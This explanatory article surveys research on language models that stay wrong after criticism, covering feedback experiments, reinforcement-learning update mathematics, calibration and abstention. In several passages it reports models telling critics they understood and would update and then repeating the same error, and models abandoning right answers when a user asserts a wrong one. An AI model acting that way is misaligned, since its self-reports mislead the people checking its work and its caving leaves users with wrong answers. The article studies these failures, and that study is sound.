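# What a model should learn from cases where it stays wrong after being criticized

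## What it means to stay wrong after criticism

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, often give another wrong answer after a user, a second model or an automatic test correctly points out an error. Developers train models partly on the models' own attempts, so they have to decide what a model should learn from these cases. Proposals range from lowering the model's confidence to changing nothing, and most of the evidence for and against them dates from 2025 and 2026.

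Suppose a model multiplies 1,234 by 5,678 digit by digit. It gets the four partial products right: 9,872, 86,380, 740,400 and 6,170,000. Then it adds the first two and writes 106,252 instead of 96,252 because it carried an extra 1. Its final answer, 7,016,652, is therefore 10,000 too high. A critic replies that the first addition is wrong. The model agrees, redoes the addition, writes 106,252 again and arrives at the same final answer.

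The exchange is made up, but its elements come from real experiments. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted the same carry error in a worked solution while trying to train small models to notice and redo their own bad steps. When a trained model noticed a mistake but failed to fix it, it almost always repeated the original wrong step. Those models received no outside criticism. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 450 five-digit multiplications, and a critic that could see the worked solution described the faulty steps. After up to ten rounds, the two Claude models had nearly everything right and the Llama models did not. The paper's title refers to this kind of shortfall.

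### Four outcomes

A criticism is valid if it correctly identifies an answer as wrong, even if it doesn't identify the faulty step or give the right answer. A persistent error is a wrong answer that remains wrong after valid criticism, even if its wording changes.

Criticism can be invalid, which is easy to overlook. Jiang and colleagues print a sample solution for 19,365 × 12,534 with four correct partial products but a total of 242,579,910. The partial products add up to 242,720,910, so a critic that relied on the printed total would have marked a right answer wrong.

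Three other things can happen when a model answers a second time. It can go from wrong to right (a repair), from right to wrong (a harm), or stay right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted all four for models that reconsidered their answers without any outside critic, so the "persistent errors" there are wrong answers that survived a second look and not, strictly, ones that survived criticism. The bookkeeping is the same. These are the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school arithmetic problems:

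| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 (stays right) | 44 (harm) |
| Wrong at first | 381 (repair) | 708 (persistent error) |

The harm rate is the share of right answers that the revision spoils: 44 of 230, or 19.1 percent. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it repairs: 381 of 1,089, or 35.0 percent. The other 65 percent of the wrong answers persist. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

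change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate.

Here the first-attempt accuracy, *a*, is only 17.4 percent, and accuracy rises by 25.5 points. A model with the same two rates but a first-attempt accuracy of 90 percent would lose about 14 points. So counting repairs or persistent errors isn't enough to determine whether a second attempt was worthwhile.

The rate of persistent error also depends on the denominator. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tabulates the same four outcomes as shares of all questions, which can make persistence look minor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another model in Zhang's study, ended with 140 persistent errors on GSM8K, which is 10.6 percent of all the questions but 52 percent of those it first got wrong.

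A model that stays wrong after criticism may repeat its old answer or give a new wrong one. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It answered wheat, received a paragraph of criticism, and answered wheat again in nearly the same words. A session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real exchanges between programmers and coding agents, is harder to classify because the agent made new edits based on the same mistaken assumption. It kept changing the wrong animation parameter after the user had corrected it.

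A model that repeats a wrong answer after criticism has not necessarily ignored the criticism, because models also repeat wrong answers when they have received none. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled independent answers to the competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, without showing the model its earlier attempts, and 47 percent of the wrong answers matched an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. A model may simply have one way of doing a problem. When Chen and colleagues showed models their previous wrong answer on mathematics and programming tasks, adding feedback on that answer cut the rate of repetition from 62.8 to 35.9 percent. A model that changed its answer might still have arrived at another wrong one, however.

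Having its earlier answer in the conversation can also make a model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models as agents, which act by writing calls to software tools. When the transcript included a failed call and its error message, the models repeated the call token for token on 19 percent of items. Before the failure, they did not write that call on any item. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that answers over 50 attempts vary less when earlier answers are in the conversation, even if those earlier answers are wrong.

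### How much a criticism contains

Criticisms differ in how much information they give the model. The least informative kind only states that the answer is wrong, like the message in the weakest condition of Jiang and colleagues' experiment, which also told the model to try again. The next kind names the faulty step, as in the multiplication above. A third kind provides evidence, such as a program's error message, a failed test with its input and output, or a reason why the answer cannot be right. The most informative kind contains the correct answer.

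Jiang and colleagues wanted criticism that didn't give away the answer, so they masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the critic's text. For ordinary multiplication they also masked the partial products, because otherwise the model would only have had to add them.

A long criticism doesn't necessarily say what the error is. In the wheat case, the critic wrote at length about timelines and high-yielding varieties and faulted the model for fixing on "one crop", but never plainly said that the crop was not wheat. Users of coding agents are often more direct. *SWE-chat* sorts their pushback into failure reports (the output is broken), rejections (the user undoes or refuses the work) and corrections (the user redirects the agent or supplies information it lacked).

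Criticism changes a model's answer much more often when it includes reasons. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), models received a note of advice while their own first answer was still in view. Correct notes fixed 23.3 percent of wrong answers when the notes gave no reasons and 71.4 percent when they did. Wrong notes led models to abandon 1.9 percent of their correct answers when the notes gave no reasons and 20.5 percent when they gave false ones, which shows that reasons can be persuasive without being valid. A finding that a model "resists criticism" therefore means little unless we know whether the criticism was correct and whether it included reasons.

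### What the trainer knows and the model does not

A trainer reviewing the multiplication has the answer key, but the model in use has only its own answer and an objection that might be mistaken.

This asymmetry recurs throughout the subject. Zhang trained a component to decide whether a model should revise its answer, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained one to decide whether an answer should reach the user. Both components were trained with labels based on the correct answers but had to run without those answers. A model must likewise be able to apply any lesson from a persistent error without access to the correct answer.

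Experiments on persistence tend to hide the risk of dropping every criticized answer. In Jiang and colleagues' loop, only wrong answers received feedback and right answers stayed unchanged, so accuracy could not fall. A model that dropped every criticized answer would have lost no accuracy there, but real users sometimes criticize right answers, and the model would drop those too.

An assistant can still be more likely right than wrong after a real user objects. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which an assistant had openly disagreed with something the user had said. Among users who replied, 23.8 percent pushed back when a judging model rated the assistant's position incorrect, and 19.3 percent did when it rated the position correct. If the assistant is right 80 percent of the time, then by Bayes' rule, pushback at these rates should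 lower that probability only to about 76 percent. The split was exploratory and depends on the judge. When a different model labeled a smaller sample, the rates were 27 and 14 percent, which would lower the probability from 80 percent to about 67.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, is one of the two main ways developers turn past answers into changes in a model. It takes a question with a good answer and raises the probability of every token in that answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes training methods by the coefficient that multiplies each token's contribution to the update. In imitation the coefficient is always 1, so the decisive line of a solution gets the same weight as the filler around it. A variant samples answers from the model itself and imitates only the correct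 ones. Its coefficient is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong answers contribute nothing to the update.

A known weakness of imitation is that demonstrations may not cover the situations a model gets itself into. Wu and colleagues describe a self-driving system that learned only from good driving and drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because its data never showed how to get back. They saw something similar in their own experiment on multiplication. A Qwen2.5 model trained on planted errors corrected 99 percent of planted errors, but only 40 percent of the natural errors made by a twin model that had seen no planted ones. Samples of planted errors had included over 95 percent of the natural ones, so a shortage of examples doesn't obviously explain the gap. Wu and colleagues suspect that natural errors depend on their context in a way that planted ones do not.

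In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to the same question. A checker scores each one, and the update makes the better ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model, describes a first training run with 16 rollouts per question. The checker compared the final answer with the known one or ran a program against test cases. A second reward encouraged the required format, but neither reward assessed the reasoning that led to the answer.

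The algorithm in that run, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), grades each rollout against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / sd.

Here *r* is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. The result, *A*, is the rollout's advantage. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that one rollout in eight is right. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(1 × 7)/8, or about 0.33. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38. One rare success thus pulls seven times as hard as each failure pushes. (The figures depend on how one computes the standard deviation, a point that *OR Else* (2026) notes; dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

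In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation also sets the strength of the whole update. The update points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one, and its multiplier is 0.33 when one rollout in eight succeeds, 0.5 when four do, and zero when none do.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout. If the multiplication above were one of the seven failures, its four correct partial products would get the same −0.38 as the bad addition. A critic who names the faulty step gives information that this kind of reward leaves out.

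### Confidence and abstention

Some of the proposed lessons change what a model reports alongside its answer and leave the answer itself unchanged. A model can attach a probability to each answer, and it is calibrated if those probabilities match the share of answers that turn out right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, giving 80 percent confidence on five of them and getting four right, then giving 40 percent on the other five and getting two right. That model is perfectly calibrated. A model that also gets six of the ten right but gives 60 percent every time is perfectly calibrated too, although its probabilities are less informative.

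The Brier score distinguishes the two models. It is the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.20 and the second 0.24, because the first separates its likely successes from its likely failures. A third model, with the same six right answers and 80 percent confidence throughout, scores 0.28. It could reach 0.24 by stating its average accuracy, 60 percent, for every answer, but to reach 0.20 it would need some knowledge of which answers are weak. As Terven and colleagues point out, a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration, since the score also rewards this ability to separate strong answers from weak ones.

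A model can also use its confidence to decide when to abstain, or decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the first model answers all ten questions, its coverage is 100 percent and its selective risk is 40 percent. If it answers only when its confidence exceeds one half, coverage drops to 50 percent and selective risk to 20 percent, since one of the five remaining answers is wrong. It avoids three errors but loses two right answers. The other model has the same confidence in every answer, so any threshold keeps all ten or none. If a system never answers, its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined.

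### Five answers

A trainer now has the record of the failed multiplication, with both wrong answers and the criticism between them. One view is that the model should learn nothing from it, because neither attempt contains a success to reinforce. A second is that the model should learn to assign a lower probability to its next answer of this sort. A third is that it should learn to abstain when given such a product. A fourth is that it should learn that it tends to fail at long multiplication even with help, so that it can predict failure before it starts. A fifth is that it should learn the correction itself and write 96,252 on the first attempt, without criticism.

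## How often models stay wrong, and under what criticism

In 2023, research on correction mostly concerned models that reviewed their own work. A model answered a question, wrote down any problems it found in the answer, and answered again. Several papers reported that this routine improved reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the gains depended on the answer key. Earlier experiments had used the key to stop the loop once the model was right, so the model revised only wrong answers. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Without the key, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, and its score fell to 74.7 percent after two rounds. In the same test, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 to 89 percent and Llama-2 from 62 to 36.5.

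GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. It changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, its accuracy fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent in one round. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The results also depended on how the request was worded. In the first round on GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell 4 points with one version and 18.5 points with another.

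The same paper tested a debate among three copies of a model. With nine responses in total, the debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. Extra attempts improve accuracy even without criticism, so a claim that criticism helps has to be based on a gain over the same number of attempts without it.

None of this showed what models do with good criticism from outside.

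### A critic with the solution in hand

Jiang and colleagues set up that favorable case in 2025. Their best critic, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer, a worked solution where the dataset had one, and every earlier attempt. After a wrong answer, the solver received the question again with all its previous answers and the criticism of each. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. Besides the five-digit multiplications, the tasks were competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a second multiplication task, in base 16.

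Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then flattened. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a target accuracy, the score of an ideal model that uses all the feedback it gets. The target is below 100 percent where the critic made mistakes. Every solver leveled off below the target. After ten rounds, the best models were still 3 to 8 percent short on GPQA and 15 to 25 percent short on AIME. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the AIME gap is about five to seven problems.

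The solver models did worst on the base-16 task. None scored above 20 percent, even though the critic's text showed the partial products and masked only the final summation. The critic was also less reliable on this task, but the solvers still fell short of the target that had been lowered to account for its mistakes.

The Llama models also received two weaker kinds of criticism, the bare verdict and criticism that the solver itself wrote after seeing the correct answer. Final accuracy generally rose with the quality of the criticism. With GPT-4.1 mini as critic, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3 percent on AIME and 96.5 percent on GPQA, which was 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than with the bare verdict. Llama-4-Scout gained 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA by the same comparison. These differences come from the content of the criticism, since solvers had just as many attempts with the bare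 verdict.

Persistent errors are rare on some tests and common on others. Llama-4-Maverick still had 3.5 percent of the GPQA questions and more than a quarter of the AIME problems wrong at the end. Claude 3.7 dates from early 2025, and newer models may well stay wrong less often on the same tests.

### What was left after ten rounds

A solver may still be wrong after ten rounds only because the feedback was poor. To check this, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, read the exchanges of the two Claude solvers and sort the unsolved questions. The category "feedback resistance" covered questions where the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver still failed to use it.

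| | Resistance | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro, with extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| TriviaQA, Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA, with extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA, Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA, with extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024, both | 100% | 0% | 0% |

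Faulty feedback sometimes steered the solver away from the correct answer. One law question asked for a homeowner's best argument after her insurer refused to pay for a fire because she had missed two premiums. The correct option was that the insurer had an independent duty to pay. The critic had this answer but kept stressing that the insurer's duty normally depends on timely payment. Faulty feedback explains up to 31 percent of the cases on these tasks where the solver seemed to persist in a wrong answer, and a trainer who treated every unsolved question as a failure to use feedback would mislabel them.

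Two human annotators checked 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96 percent of the time. The labels still deserve some caution. Several percentages are probably based on very few questions, since 85.7 and 14.3 percent are six sevenths and one seventh, which would fit a total of seven. The standard for "clear" feedback was also generous, as the paper's own example of resistance is the wheat answer, where the criticism was roundabout. And the label means only that the solver didn't use usable feedback, which could be because it stuck to its answer or because it could not do the work.

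The solvers' statements did not help distinguish these. When Jiang and colleagues asked them whether they understood the feedback and would update their view, they answered yes more than 95 percent of the time. In one problem, the task was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the center than to any corner. Llama-4-Scout assumed that the region was a half-size rectangle and answered 1/4 instead of the correct 1/2. The critic explained that the region's boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the center to the corners, and are generally oblique. Llama-4-Scout replied that its understanding had changed and repeated the point about bisectors correctly, but then described a half-size region again and answered 1/4.

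### Forcing a different answer

Jiang and colleagues tried to stop a solver from repeating the same wrong answers. They first raised the sampling temperature by 0.15 each round, which makes less probable words more likely to appear. The answers became more varied but hardly more accurate. They then drew 25 responses per round, discarded those whose final answer the solver had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. If no new answers were left, they picked from the old ones.

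This helped on all four datasets tested, but each still fell short of its target. The shortfall is strange on a four-option test like GPQA, because a solver whose old answers are excluded can make at most three different wrong choices before only the right one remains. To fail after ten rounds, it has to repeatedly produce sets of 25 answers with nothing new in them, unless some of its answers were unreadable. In the ordinary runs, too, solvers stuck to one or two options even after several rounds of criticism, rather than working through the options by elimination.

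### Which errors persist

Jiang and colleagues looked for features that would predict which errors survive. Confidence gave the clearest result, at least on one way of measuring it. They sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped the ones with the same final answer, and computed the semantic entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of group *i*. If all 50 answers agree, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two answers it is about 0.69. Where entropy was lowest, feedback repaired almost none of the wrong answers. At higher entropy it repaired 40 to 80 percent of them. The published abstract accordingly describes high-confidence answers as resistant to correction.

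However, the solver produced those 50 answers with its earlier answer and the criticism already in the prompt. Low entropy on a wrong answer therefore means that the solver keeps giving one answer after reading the criticism, which is nearly a description of persistence. A measure taken before the criticism would be more useful for prediction. The paper's appendix has one, the average probability that Llama-4-Scout gave to each token of its first answer. It predicted well whether the first answer was right, but poorly whether criticism would fix a wrong one. The gains from criticism peaked at middling confidence on GPQA and followed no pattern on TriviaQA.

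Three other explanations had little support. Errors about well-known people and things, judged by Wikipedia page views, were not consistently more or less persistent than others. Errors on longer problems were not consistently more persistent either. Llama-4-Scout solved 2.2 percent of five-digit multiplications and 0.9 percent of six-digit ones on its first attempt, yet it improved more on the six-digit set. The models also mostly got stuck on different questions. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one Llama model missed, only one was missed by all three. The overlap was largest on AIME, where all three missed 5 of 14.

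Whether an error persists after criticism depends heavily on the model as well as the question, so a trainer can't use the same list of persistent errors for every model.

### How much comes from trying again

A model will solve more problems in ten attempts than in one, even if it ignores the feedback between them. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*. They used thirteen open-weight models with between 1 and 120 billion parameters, and paired each model as a student with every model as a teacher, including itself, for 169 pairs per task. The tasks were olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), programming contests (Codeforces), puzzles that require learning a new rule (Linguini) and visual grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

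After a wrong attempt, the teacher wrote feedback without seeing the correct answer. It did see test results for programs and an automatic report of mismatches for grid puzzles. In a comparison condition, the student got no feedback, only a request to revise its solution. The table gives the average gain from the first to the tenth attempt, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the share of initially wrong answers that were still wrong at the end, calculated from the same averages.

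| | Request to revise | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | +20.7 (73%) | +24.7 (68%) | +36.9 (52%) |
| Codeforces | +17.8 (73%) | +23.8 (64%) | +35.1 (47%) |
| Linguini | +7.6 (92%) | +9.1 (91%) | +17.6 (82%) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | +11.6 (88%) | +17.1 (81%) | +23.1 (74%) |

On Omni-MATH, then, a student working without a teacher could make more than half the gain it made with its best teacher. A student's own feedback added little on most tasks, much as the 2023 results would suggest. Even with the best teacher, about half of the initially wrong answers in mathematics and programming were still wrong after ten attempts, as were most of those in the puzzles.

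Students were asked for "a corrected solution" only when they were wrong, so the request to revise carried the same information as a bare verdict. The best teacher was chosen for each student after the results were known, which favors lucky pairings. Averaged over all teachers, the gain on Omni-MATH was 28.3 points, about 8 more than from the request to revise, while the best teacher's gain was 16 more than from that request. The ARC-AGI-1 runs were not well matched. Gemma4-31B solved 10.5 percent of the puzzles at its first attempt in the no-feedback runs and 53.3 percent in the runs with its own feedback, although it had not yet received any feedback in either.

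The averages also hide large differences between students. On Omni-MATH, Llama-8B gained 15.2 points from retrying without feedback and 40.8 with feedback from its best teacher. GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.3 points from retrying and 15.0 with the best of thirteen teachers, a difference of only 0.7 points. With its own feedback, it gained 6.6 points, less than from retrying alone.

Most of the gain came early. The second attempt accounted for 31 to 58 percent of it, depending on the task, and the first five attempts accounted for 71 to 87 percent. The Claude and Llama curves in the earlier experiment flattened after about the same number of attempts. An error that remains after three or four rounds of this sort will probably remain after the next few. Cupiał and colleagues recommend short exchanges with informative feedback for collecting training data.

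### The student matters more than the teacher

Cupiał and colleagues tested the full grid of student and teacher models, so they could compare how much each role mattered. The choice of student accounted for 80 to 96 percent of the variation in gains between pairs, and the choice of teacher for 1 to 13 percent. Still, switching a given student from its worst teacher to its best raised final accuracy by 9 to 16 points on average.

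They read this as evidence that the ability to act on feedback is the main bottleneck. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because the gains in this analysis include whatever the student would have gained by retrying without criticism. That part depends on the student, not the criticism, and it ranged from 7.4 points for Llama-1B to 49.6 for Qwen3.5-27B on Omni-MATH. Measuring only the gain over retrying would be a fairer test of which models use criticism well.

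Better evidence comes from comparing two strong students. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B started at 68 percent correct and Gemma4-31B at 58 percent. After ten attempts, averaged over teachers, GPT-OSS-120B had reached about 81 percent and Gemma4-31B had reached 91 percent. About 59 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's initial errors persisted, compared with 21 percent of Gemma4-31B's. A high score on first attempts therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate of persistence.

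In 30 to 41 percent of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that solved fewer problems itself got better results. Giving teachers the answer helped mostly where they had been guessing. In a smaller grid of four Gemma models, giving them the answer raised final accuracy on Linguini from 19.5 to 46.3 percent but made little difference on Omni-MATH.

### Revisions that miss the point

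Scores alone don't show how a model responded to criticism. *Seq@K* (2026) examined models' revisions over up to five attempts. On two programming benchmarks, some models resubmitted exactly the code that had just failed, DeepSeek and Qwen models apparently more often than the others. Other revisions didn't change what the feedback was about, but changed something else. In one case, a model kept changing parts of its answer that nobody had questioned, and failed the same requirement five times in a row.

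Revisions that met some of the feedback succeeded more often, but many that met all of it still failed because they fixed one requirement and broke another that had already been met. Scoring the whole answer counts such a revision as a persistent error, while scoring each requirement separately records both the fix and the new error. A trainer who treats the revision as a plain failure ignores the fix.

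Exact repetition may have little to do with the criticism. When *Feedback That Backfires* replaced the error message after a failed tool call with a neutral message, most of the tendency to repeat the call remained.

### Saying "wrong" and saying what is right

Feedback in these experiments mixes an objection with information. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two for short factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 TriviaQA questions and got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then continued each conversation with different follow-up messages.

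| Follow-up message | Repairs, of 81 | Harms, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The row for bare objections comes closest to the definition of valid criticism when the answer objected to is wrong. Of the 81 wrong answers, 69 (85 percent) stayed wrong after the objection. The same objection turned 60 percent of the right answers wrong, so objecting to every answer cut accuracy from 59.5 to 30 percent.

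Models changed their answers mainly because the user stated an answer, whether or not an objection came with it. A wrong answer from the user was almost as effective as a correct one, and led models to abandon 77 of 119 right answers. Most of the cases where a correct answer from the user seemed to do harm are scoring artifacts. When a model corrects itself after the user states the correct answer, it may be copying. That would explain why stating the answer worked less well on arithmetic, where a model that checks the number also has to get the working right. Among GSM8K problems that were still wrong after a request to answer again, models corrected 44 percent when given the correct answer and 10 percent when told "Try again".

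### Errors that survive a second request

Tran then tried several different third messages on the 81 errors, all of which had survived one request to answer again. Repeating the request fixed one error at first and a total of two by the fifth turn. Asking only the original question in a fresh chat fixed none. Giving the model the correct answer fixed between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the phrasing, though hedging ("I think it's ...") made little difference.

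These errors had survived only a re-ask, not a substantive criticism. The model was given no indication that anything was wrong, and was told not to change its answer unless it was sure of a mistake. Its failure in a fresh chat is also less surprising because Tran had it choose the most probable token at every step, which should produce the same answer to the same question in an empty chat. A fresh chat with some randomness would better test whether the model can find the answer at all.

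The pattern held in repetitions on 230 further errors from Qwen2.5-7B, 160 from Llama-3-8B, 139 from Mistral-7B and 61 from Qwen2.5-32B. Tran decided in advance that the repetitions would pass only if every message without an answer in it repaired less than 15 percent of errors. Requests to answer again, fresh chats and an offer to abstain repaired at most 5 percent. The most effective message without an answer, which prompted the model but supplied nothing, repaired about 10 percent. Under a different scoring method, that message repaired exactly 15 percent of Llama's errors, which is borderline. All the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and nobody asked them to reason step by step.

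### Evidence with and without the answer

Users rarely supply a verified answer, so Tran also tried selecting text the way a search engine does. For each question, a standard keyword ranking (BM25) picked one sentence from TriviaQA's source documents, and the next message presented it as a retrieved note. The top-ranked sentence corrected 22 to 27 percent of the persistent errors. Success depended on whether the sentence contained the answer. Pooled over four models, it corrected 90 of 111 errors when it did and 20 of 330 when it didn't.

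Sentences without the correct answer also led models to abandon answers that had been right. Three models kept only 65 to 78 percent of those answers, and the fourth kept 30 percent. Checking beforehand that each sentence contains the correct answer prevents much of this on TriviaQA, but it requires knowing that answer. A filter that looked for the model's own answer instead repaired only 2 to 12 percent of errors, as one might expect when that answer is wrong.

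*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) found something similar in a model playing puzzle games. It examined eight levels on which the model had made an especially inefficient playthrough. In six of them, the model had found a useful rule and then misread evidence already in its tool output. At the point of the error, the experimenters gave it either five sentences of advice to check its work or a note stating the fact it had missed. The note made its next step match that of a successful playthrough more often, but the advice did not.

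The benefit did not extend to whole games, so supplying one missing fact can fix the next step and still leave the task unsolved. The average score was 19.19 in 975 plays with a package that combined such notes with other aids and 18.84 in 975 plays without it, a difference well within the noise.

### Offering a way out

Tran also gave the model the option of replying "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. It abstained on 94 percent of the persistent errors and answered the rest wrong again. But it also abstained on 62 percent of the answers that had been right both times, so the 94 percent figure alone would make the model seem better at recognizing its weak answers than it is.

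There were 81 persistent errors and 114 answers that stayed right. Before the model was given the option to abstain, coverage was 100 percent and selective risk was 42 percent. With that option, it answered about 5 of the questions it had persistently got wrong and 43 of those it had got right. Coverage fell to about a quarter and selective risk to about 10 percent, assuming that the 43 answers stayed right. That may be worthwhile where errors do serious harm, but nearly half of the abstentions withheld an answer that had been right. Abstaining on a persistent error also makes a model safer without teaching it the right answer.

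### Four measures of confidence

A change in confidence might reveal a persistent error. Tran tracked four commonly used measures of confidence on the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how confident it is. The likelihood of the answer is the average probability of its tokens. P(True) is the probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer. The fourth measure is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Tran trained it to separate right from wrong first answers and then left it unchanged.

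| Average change after the follow-up | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the model was only asked to answer again, its stated confidence fell and likelihood rose. When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose sharply, but stated confidence still fell. The probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong after the request, and by 0.64 on answers that were corrected after the user supplied the right one. The score rose for the model's final answer whether or not it was correct, so a trainer who treated it as a measure of truth would conclude that the persistent errors had become more credible.

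The measures also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Tran scored each by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On first answers, stated confidence scored 0.56, while likelihood, the probe and P(True) scored about 0.85. After an objection that named a wrong answer, stated confidence rose to 0.73, likelihood and the probe fell to about 0.64, and P(True) barely changed, at 0.86.

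This particular pattern doesn't carry over well to other models, although the measures disagreed with one another on those models too. Stated confidence fell consistently only on Qwen2.5-7B. On questions the probe had not been trained on, its score still rose on persistent errors for that model and Llama-3-8B, but not for four others.

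## The view that nothing should be learned

A trainer can discard the episode and put the effort into another question. Many training systems already do this with questions that a model keeps getting wrong, and the mathematics of the usual update is a good reason to do so.

A persistent error consists of only two wrong answers, which is weak evidence that the model can't answer the question. A model that succeeds half the time will fail two independent attempts a quarter of the time. A trainer who uses reinforcement learning therefore samples a group of new rollouts and, if some are right, trains the model on the group as usual. The argument for learning nothing concerns groups in which every rollout is wrong.

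### No success to compare with

GRPO grades rollouts against one another, and in an all-wrong group they all have the same reward, 0. Each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0 and the reward changes nothing in the model. (The standard deviation is 0 as well, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

This happens often on hard questions, even ones the model can sometimes solve. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, the probability that sixteen rollouts all fail is 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent. With eight rollouts it is 66 percent.

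A mixed group can also produce a weak update, because the update's strength depends on how evenly the group is split between right and wrong rollouts. With *k* of *G* rollouts right, the strength is √(k(G − k))/G, which for sixteen rollouts is 0.24 with one success and peaks at 0.5 with eight. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95 percent of the average strength of an unlimited group takes 11 rollouts for a question the model gets right half the time and 69 for one it gets right 5 percent of the time. Extra sampling can recover a signal from hard questions, but it takes about six times as many rollouts.

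When every answer is wrong, the average update is zero even if the trainer gives each answer a reward of −1 and doesn't subtract the mean. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and all three are wrong. Penalizing A lowers the model's internal score for A by 0.4 and raises the scores for B and C by 0.3 and 0.1, up to a common factor. Penalizing either B or C raises the score for A by 0.6. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the changes to A are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, which add up to zero. The changes to B and C cancel too. In any single group of sampled answers, the changes may not cancel completely, but what remains is sampling noise. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right and the model never succeeds, zero is the correct average update.

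### Replacing the group

*DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made discarding a routine step called dynamic sampling. The system samples 16 rollouts per question and drops the question if they are all right or all wrong. It keeps sampling questions until the batch is full of ones with both right and wrong rollouts.

The developers added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes, and the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50 percent. They were mainly worried about all-right groups, which become more common as a model improves, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of replacing these from that of replacing all-wrong groups. Neither kind contributes anything when left in the batch, so the benefit presumably comes from the replacements. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions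 that replacing groups requires extra sampling. *DAPO* argues that a few very long rollouts usually take up most of the generation time anyway, and reports that training reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling.

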